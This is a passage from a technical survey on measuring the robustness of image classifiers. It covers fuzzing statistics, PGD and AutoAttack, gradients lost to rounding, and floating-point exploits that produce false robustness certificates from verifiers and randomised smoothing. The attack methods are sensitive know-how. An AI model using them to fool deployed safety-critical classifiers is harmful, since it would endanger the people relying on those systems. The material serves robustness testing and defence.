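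As an extreme case, suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 mutants from ten seeds, and the mutants of each seed are so similar that they all pass or all fail. The run then amounts to ten independent tests. If nothing fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, whereas the formula with $N = 10{,}000$ would give 0.03%. Real mutants are less alike, but when Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer used TensorFuzz's selection rule, it never selected roughly 90% of its seeds.

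The bias can also work the other way, because a fuzzer that steers towards failures makes each test more likely to fail. A clean run may then be stronger evidence than the same number of random tests. The tester usually can't tell which effect is larger. Odena and Goodfellow found no NaN in a million random samples. If those samples were independent, the NaN rate under that noise was probably below 3 in a million, yet their fuzzer found a NaN in every run.

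Researchers have tried to correct for this bias when testing conventional software. *STADS* (2018) treats each new program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next test will discover one. It reports that adaptive bias strongly affects the estimates early in a run and matters less as discoveries slow down. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a study which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) points out that the count of new bugs can level off because the fuzzer is stuck in one region, even though bugs remain elsewhere.

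A tester who wants the $3/N$ bound can draw new independent perturbations after the fuzzer finishes and apply the bound only to those.

### From failures in noise to the nearest error

Even a sound bound on the failure rate doesn't say how far away the failures are. Ford and colleagues worked out the distance for a flat decision boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is also a Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the failure rate is therefore

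$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a failure rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$. Reducing the failure rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, only about doubles the distance, to $0.1 \times 4.75 = 0.48$. A distance of 1 would require a failure rate of about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, which is too low to confirm by random testing.

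The noisy images are much further away. The noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If one noisy image in a million fails at that distance and the boundary is flat, there is another failure at a distance of 0.48. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by 0.0012, less than a third of one step in an 8-bit image.

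Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the error PGD found was close to the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Since PGD can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

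Individual images fit less neatly. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.08$ became "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. (For a CIFAR-10 image, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081 from a failure rate of 0.21% at $\sigma = 0.04$. The formula gives 0.115, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

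The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same expression as an upper bound, without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary. If the failure rate $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape with the same failure rate gives a larger median distance.

The theorem limits the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy image, not from the clean image. Suppose a network fails on every image more than 38.96 away from a clean one, and on no others. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the length of the noise hardly varies, and it exceeds 38.96 about 1% of the time. A typical noisy image is then about 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.23, while the clean image is almost 39 from one. So failures in noise don't prove that the clean image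 has an adversarial example nearby. The measurements make one likely for ordinary photograph classifiers, but Ford and colleagues also found an MNIST network that adversarial training had made more resistant to small changes but no more accurate in noise.

### Rare failures close to the input

Failures can also be much closer than their rarity suggests. Let $u$ be the distance an image has moved from the clean one in a particular direction, and suppose the network's margin is

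$$m = |u - 0.1| - 0.0000005$$

where a negative value means a wrong answer. A small ReLU network can compute this gentle function, whose slope never exceeds 1. It fails only on a flat sheet one millionth thick, at a distance of 0.1. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ hits the sheet about 2.4 times in a million. From that failure rate, the flat-boundary formula would put the nearest error at 0.46. Making the sheet thinner lowers the failure rate as far as one likes without moving the sheet away.

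Gilmer and colleagues found errors close to random inputs in a trained network that had made none in a very large random test. The network had to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It correctly classified 10 million random points from each sphere, so its error rate on either was probably below 3 in 10 million. Using projected gradient descent (PGD) restricted to the inner sphere, they still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

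Their theorem for this dataset limits the average distance to about 0.22 even at an error rate of 3 in 10 million.

They could check a simpler network without any search. Its boundary was the ellipsoid

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \cdots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 = 1$$

where $z$ is the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points it too passed 20 million random tests, although well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. At a random point the wrong coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards a single bad axis.

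Photograph classifiers have the same gap between random and worst-case performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network in several ways. They tested how often correctly classified images kept their labels when every pixel value changed by a random amount up to a limit of 0.03 or 0.12. The last column gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

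| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Labels kept, noise up to 0.03 | Labels kept, noise up to 0.12 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| On images with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

For about 90% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly, it also classified at least 99% of the copies with the fainter noise correctly. AutoAttack still caused the network to misclassify essentially all of these images.

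### Gradient attacks and AutoAttack

A gradient attack uses the network's slopes to search for a failure instead of waiting for noise to hit one. For L-infinity changes, PGD repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = P\left(x_k + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x_k))\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ clips the result to the permitted box and the legal pixel range. The attack starts from the original image or from a random point in the box. Each step needs one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards to compute the gradient.

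*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified two common reasons why PGD misses adversarial examples. The first is its fixed step size. In the example with the thin sheet, an attack that follows the gradient in steps of 0.03 moves to 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, then alternates between 0.12 and 0.09 forever. If it halved the step each time it overshot, it would land on the sheet after about 16 halvings.

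Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. A 100-step run has only eight such checks, so even Auto-PGD could miss a sheet this thin.

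The second reason is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident, and rounding can then erase it altogether. Croce and Hein proposed a loss based on the ratio of two gaps between logits:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is $-2/3$. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes neither the loss nor the network's answer.

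AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes to square patches and uses only the network's outputs.

Square Attack works much like a fuzzer, except that it keeps a mutation when the loss rises instead of when coverage does.

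An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. A successful attack proves that the image has an adversarial example, but an image can have one even if all four attacks fail. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those test images, and only a verifier can give a lower bound.

A weak attack can give a very loose bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for all but two it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 of them, it was more than 10% lower. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to reduce its highest losses under random noise. Its robust accuracy was 41.8% against ten steps of PGD, 33.5% against 20 steps, and 0% against an attack that used the margin as its loss.

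### The best known result on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. A large network reached this score after adversarial training that included 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but about one in five of those has a known adversarial example within the 8/255 limit. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

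The network in second place adds an operation called MeanSparse to one of these adversarially trained networks. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but a stronger attack that worked around the operation lowered its score to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks like these, designed for a particular defence, and ranks each network by its lowest known score.

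Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses only the AutoAttack figures and so names the MeanSparse network as the most robust. Bunzel counts 98 robust networks in this category, none published after 2024.

### Failure probability or worst case

Almost every photograph classifier has adversarial examples, so finding one is of little use for comparing networks. Webb and colleagues argue that some risk is acceptable in most applications, but developers need to know how large it is. For example, the maker of a self-driving car can't expect a perfect object classifier but still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, adds that safety engineers already work with failure probabilities, such as the probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system will fail when it is needed.

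Worst-case robustness also reduces accuracy. Bunzel found that the 98 robust networks were on average 12 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls adversarial training overly conservative and proposes training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all.

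Zhang and colleagues disagree that this needs separate training methods, because adversarial training usually improves resistance to random noise too. However, their measure excludes images that the network misclassified without noise. Multiplying the share of labels kept by the accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough estimate of accuracy on all images. With noise up to 0.03, this estimate is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. With noise up to 0.12, the figures are about 45% and 80%. Which network is better therefore depends on the amount of random noise.

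To estimate very small failure rates, Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and calculate the score $s$ for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest scores, and make the lowest of these scores the new threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
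4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, where the network fails.

If this takes six rounds that each keep 10%, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated. Ten billion ordinary random samples per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds instead of three minutes.

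Like DiffChaser, splitting depends on scores that rise as the input approaches a failure. If the scores don't rise near a failure, splitting can miss it too, so an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no failure exists.

An attacker chooses the perturbation and has no reason to draw it from the tester's distribution. Webb and colleagues accept this security objection to random testing, and say that where there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Even an attacker who can only guess benefits from repeated attempts. If 1% of random perturbations fool a network, they have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

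Zhang and colleagues found that training a network on random noise raised the share of labels it kept under random perturbations from 97.64% to 99.12%, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to zero. This contradicts *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which equates a higher probability of surviving random perturbations with better "intrinsic security".

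## Rounding errors in attacks and in robustness proofs

Strong attacks and mathematical proofs are the usual alternatives to fuzzing for judging a network's worst-case robustness. Both rely on computer arithmetic, whose rounding errors can make a sensitive network look robust. An attack can stall because the gradient it follows has rounded to zero. A proof that holds for the exact function can fail for the program that computes it, because the program rounds.

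### Attack gradients that round to zero

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. To find the gradient for a pixel, the program multiplies each of these numbers by the rate at which the corresponding logit changes with the pixel, then adds the results.

Suppose A is the correct class, B is the only other class, and brightening a pixel raises $z_A$ at a rate of 3 and $z_B$ at a rate of 1. The exact gradient is $3(p_A - 1) + p_B = -2p_B$. It is always negative, so an attack that wants a higher loss should darken the pixel. In FP32, the result depends on the margin:

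| Margin | Exact gradient | $p_A - 1$ in FP32 | $p_B$ in FP32 | Gradient in FP32 | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.24 | Darkens the pixel |
| 20 | −4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | +2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Brightens the pixel |
| 120 | −1.5 × 10⁻⁵² | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

At a margin of 20, $p_A$ rounds to 1, so the half of the gradient that depends on $p_A - 1$ becomes zero and the attack moves in the wrong direction. A program can avoid this by computing $p_A - 1$ as minus the sum of the other probabilities, but at a margin of 120 those have underflowed to zero too. The log-sum-exp formula keeps the loss finite but does not restore the gradient. In exact arithmetic, the small size of the gradient would not hinder the attack, because PGD with L-infinity changes uses only the gradient's sign.

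Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, owed much of its apparent success to this effect. It trains a network with the logits divided by a "temperature" such as 100 before the softmax, and removes the division after training. The network learns larger logits to compensate for the division, and these are far too large for an ordinary softmax. Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation reduced an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

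Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that distilled networks still had adversarial examples. Dividing the logits by the temperature, as in training, restores a usable gradient. In the example, this reduces the margin from 120 to 1.2 and makes $p_B$ 0.23, so the attack correctly darkens the pixel. Their attacks that worked directly on the logits fooled distilled networks every time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found the same kind of mistake in newer defences. Of the nine it examined from a single conference, seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Not all of these were rounding problems. Some defences used operations with no useful gradient, and others added randomness.

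### Losses that rescale the logits

One remedy is to avoid the exponential altogether. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, so its gradient in the example is $1 - 3 = -2$ at any margin. The ratio of logit gaps in AutoAttack serves the same purpose. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, object that such losses ignore most of the logits. They keep the cross-entropy but rescale what goes into it:

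$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}\left(\frac{t\,z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}},\ y\right)$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest logits, and the program treats their difference as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, these two logits always differ by $t$. The 2023 version, MIFPE, fixed $t$ at 1. The new version, T-MIFPE, chooses $t$ before every step to maximize the gradient relative to an assumed maximum rounding error.

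The best $t$ depends on whether the attack is untargeted (any wrong class will do) or targeted (it wants a particular class), and on whether it has already succeeded:

| | Not yet successful | Already successful |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | A moderate $t$ | The largest $t$ that avoids underflow |
| Targeted | The largest $t$ that avoids underflow | A moderate $t$ |

In the "moderate" cases, raising $t$ magnifies the gradient at first, then shrinks it as the softmax saturates. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to $t/(1 + e^t)$, which peaks at $t \approx 1.28$. In the other two cases, the gradient keeps growing with $t$, so T-MIFPE raises $t$ until the gap between the largest logit and the logit of the correct class (or the target, if there is one) is about 103, just before that class's probability becomes zero in FP32. It keeps $t$ at 1 or above in these cases.

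For two classes, the gradient at $t = 1$ is already within 4% of its peak, which leaves little room to improve on MIFPE. The experiments agree. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss and compared the results with AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900. These are the robust accuracies for four of the networks, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
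|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large network with adversarial training | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, "neural level sets" | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, margin-based training (MMA) | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

In the second row, the cross-entropy attack made the network appear nearly twice as robust, so the choice of loss can be badly misleading. The third row shows that rescaling doesn't replace a varied set of attacks, since AutoAttack still found adversarial examples for another 7% of the images.

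Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point error. This explanation is plausible for a very confident network, but most of the networks they tested were adversarially trained, which usually makes networks less confident. With three or more classes, rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so the attack would move in a different direction even in exact arithmetic. Repeating the cross-entropy attack in double precision would help separate the two effects. Their experiments covered only untargeted attacks, so the targeted half of the theory remains untested.

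### What a verifier bounds

A verifier tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the network's answer. It computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and if that bound is positive, the answer can't change.

Tracking only the range of each value can give loose bounds, as it can in the search for numerical defects. If a pixel $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the logits are $z_A = 3x$ and $z_B = 2x + 0.1$, the ranges give a lower bound of $1.2 - 1.3 = -0.1$ on the margin, although the true margin, $x - 0.1$, is never below 0.3. An incomplete verifier may therefore fail to prove robustness. A complete verifier finds the true minimum, at least in principle, but usually takes much longer.

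A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding can undermine soundness both in the verifier's own calculations and in the network that people eventually run. Using exact fractions in the verifier would fix the rounding in its calculations but not in the network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this gap into an attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They used small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary trained weights, and searched as follows:

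1. Take a test image that the verifier calls robust and darken it until the verifier only just calls it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the permitted box with almost the smallest margin.
3. Run the real program on that image, nudge small patches by up to 0.0000002 per pixel and keep any change that lowers the margin.

They tried this with 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the convolutions, which made 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the program misclassified although the verifier had ruled out such an error. Winograd's method, the least accurate of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

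CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds prevented false proofs here. Jia and Rinard needed a specially constructed network to make it produce one.

Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks for which numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software led to false claims of robustness. Sound verifiers that only propagate bounds don't have this weakness, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity note in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), but they can still give wrong results for the deployed program.

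### The theoretical network and the deployed one

Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, an exact function of real numbers, from the deployed network, whose output also depends on the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. If that order varies between runs, the deployed network can produce different outputs for the same input, and a practically sound verifier would have to bound all of them.

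Interval arithmetic with outward rounding (lower ends down, upper ends up) always contains the exact answer. It may not contain what the program returns. Take the sum of 1, 1, 256 and −256 in BF16:

- Adding from left to right gives 2, then 258, then 2. BF16 can represent each of these exactly, so the interval contains only the number 2.
- A program that starts with 256 computes 256 + 1, which rounds to 256. It loses the second 1 in the same way, and after subtracting 256 it returns 0.

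The interval is correct for real numbers, but the program's answer is outside it. If the verifier had followed the program's order of operations, its interval would have run from 0 to 4 and contained both answers.

Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fixed rounding mode if the program may add the numbers in any order. A verifier could keep its lower bound valid by adding the numbers in the order that gives the smallest result. But sorting them from largest to smallest doesn't always produce that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. On networks built to behave differently in different environments, every verifier they tested missed some of the deployed behaviour.

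A bound that holds for any order avoids the search. In the example, the absolute values add up to 514 and the program rounds three times, so the classical worst-case bound allows an error of about 6 in any order. The range is then about −4 to 8, which is wide but safe.

### False certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives class A with probability at least $p > 1/2$, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change shorter than

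$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the L2 norm. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this radius is about 1.16. In practice, one estimates $p$ from perhaps 100,000 samples and accepts a small chance, typically 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong.

The theorem behind randomized smoothing works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. Voráček and Hein (2022) found in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that much of this overlap can disappear in floating point, because when a program adds noise to a number and rounds the sum, the last digits can contain a trace of the original number.

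Their simplest example is a classifier that takes one pixel as input. It subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back and outputs 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always outputs 1. In floating point it output 1 for practically all noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the smoothed classifier's output changes at 0, only 0.82 away.

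Voráček and Hein's repair draws each noisy pixel value directly from a list of whole numbers, using probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding floating-point noise to the image. The certified radius in the example falls to 0.6, which is small enough for the guarantee to hold. When the same noise was reused for every image, the repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.82 for the original.

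This approach has an advantage over the other proofs because its theorem applies to almost any classifier, including the rounded program itself. The repaired certificate therefore also covers rounding inside the network, provided that the program's output for one input doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

### Making other proofs cover the program

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step, which makes errors easier to control. Jia and Rinard suggest choosing a step more than twice the largest possible error. If the exact answer must be a multiple of 0.01 and the error is at most 0.004, a computed value of 0.3237 must come from an exact answer of 0.32, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. A verifier still has to model how the program converts each product back to a multiple of the step, because Shin's INT8 networks diverged between devices during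 this conversion.

Fixing the order of operations also works, because bounds computed with the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed program are sound for that program. The verifier must then account for every relevant detail of the software and hardware, and *TAO* (2025) notes that making operations reproducible slows them significantly and takes significant engineering work.

Murray instead subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the exact margin, and certifies an input if, for every wrong class,

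$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the margin the program computes. The first allowance, $E_{\text{centre}}$, covers the difference between this margin and the exact one. $L\epsilon$ covers the largest drop in the exact margin within distance $\epsilon$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ covers the rounding error at any other input in the ball. With a margin of 2 and $L\epsilon = 1.5$, allowances of 0.2 each leave 0.1 and the proof succeeds. Allowances of 0.3 each would make it fail, even if the network is in fact robust.

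Rounding needs its own terms because a Lipschitz constant can't describe it. Two inputs can in principle be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold, which changes the output by a fixed amount. Murray's bounds on the sums hold for any order of summation, and the method also checks that no input in the ball causes overflow.

For a model that isn't yet in use, one can tighten the allowances by also running it in double precision and measuring the actual error at $x$ and the size of the activations. The table gives the share of test images that each method both certified and classified correctly in FP32:

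| Dataset | $\epsilon$ (L2) | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its input vectors are much longer relative to the permitted change, and the rounding allowance grows with their length. Another verifier, ERAN, makes a separate allowance for every product. Its certified share on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, although Murray had configured ERAN to count only part of the FP32 rounding error.

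In FP16, neither method certified anything. Murray's program rejects any layer whose number of inputs times the unit roundoff is 1 or more, which is also where Beuzeville and colleagues' worst-case bound no longer applies. Many chips keep running totals in FP32, and a method that modelled this could do better, but Murray leaves that to future work.

### The gap in ordinary networks

The evidence suggests that false certificates occur in untampered FP32 networks, but only at tiny radii. Murray tested a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. For each of three ordinary networks, a search found inputs that were certified as robust but were not robust in the FP32 program. The certified radii for these inputs were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With the same networks in FP16, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

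Murray then searched at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, using PGD to look for an 8-bit image within the radius of each certified test image that the program classified differently from that test image. The search found none. PGD can miss failures, so this doesn't prove that the certificates are true, but the result is unsurprising because most test images passed the check by a margin much larger than the rounding error. Murray found false certificates at these radii only after altering the weights to magnify rounding errors.

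Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, had much more success against unmodified models because they searched right at the edge of the certified radius. For a linear classifier, that radius is the distance to the decision boundary, $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|$, and rounding can make the computed value slightly too large. They moved the input towards the boundary by the computed radius and tried many neighbouring floating-point values. The attack worked for more than half of their random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the MNIST images they tried on a neural network. For those figures, they computed the length of the change in ordinary floating point. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the attack worked less often but still sometimes succeeded.

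Some of these violations fall inside the certified radius by a margin that first appears at the thirteenth decimal place. They disprove the guarantee but matter little to someone concerned with visible changes to a photograph. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe fix, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even after subtracting 0.1, and they recommend computing the radius using interval arithmetic that rounds outward.

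Results are similar for randomised smoothing. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies from Voráček and Hein's repaired procedure and the standard one never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. By contrast, in Yu and colleagues' worst case, the choice of loss changed the measured robust accuracy by 39 points. For networks that nobody has tampered with, a stalled attack therefore seems a greater danger in practice than a rounding error in a robustness proof.

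### Running the deployed program

A fuzzer tests the program itself rather than a mathematical model of it. If it finds a permitted image that changes the answer, the failure is real for that software on that machine, even if the network has been proved robust in real-number arithmetic. It can also expose mistakes that no rounding allowance covers, such as the ignored INT8 scales that Shin found on the Qualcomm chip.

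Szász and colleagues describe a search of this kind as complete but not sound. If it reports "robust" whenever it finds nothing, it labels every robust network correctly but also labels some non-robust networks as robust. The result applies only to the environment in which the search ran, so a tester should repeat the search for each device, number format and batch size in use.

Random mutation alone would be unlikely to find Jia and Rinard's failures, many of which depend on margins of less than a millionth. Their method succeeded because it first used the verifier to find an image with almost no margin, then tested the real program on small random changes to that image. The random search found failures in all 35 cases where the real program's margin was below 0.00000083, including 18 where the program was already wrong before any changes. Testers can apply the same method by fuzzing around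 the weakest points a verifier finds instead of around ordinary test images.

Verifying the program's source code would give a proof that covers the arithmetic the program actually performs, but current tools can do this only for small networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight software verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 problems without a wrong verdict and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also reported 121 failures that didn't exist.
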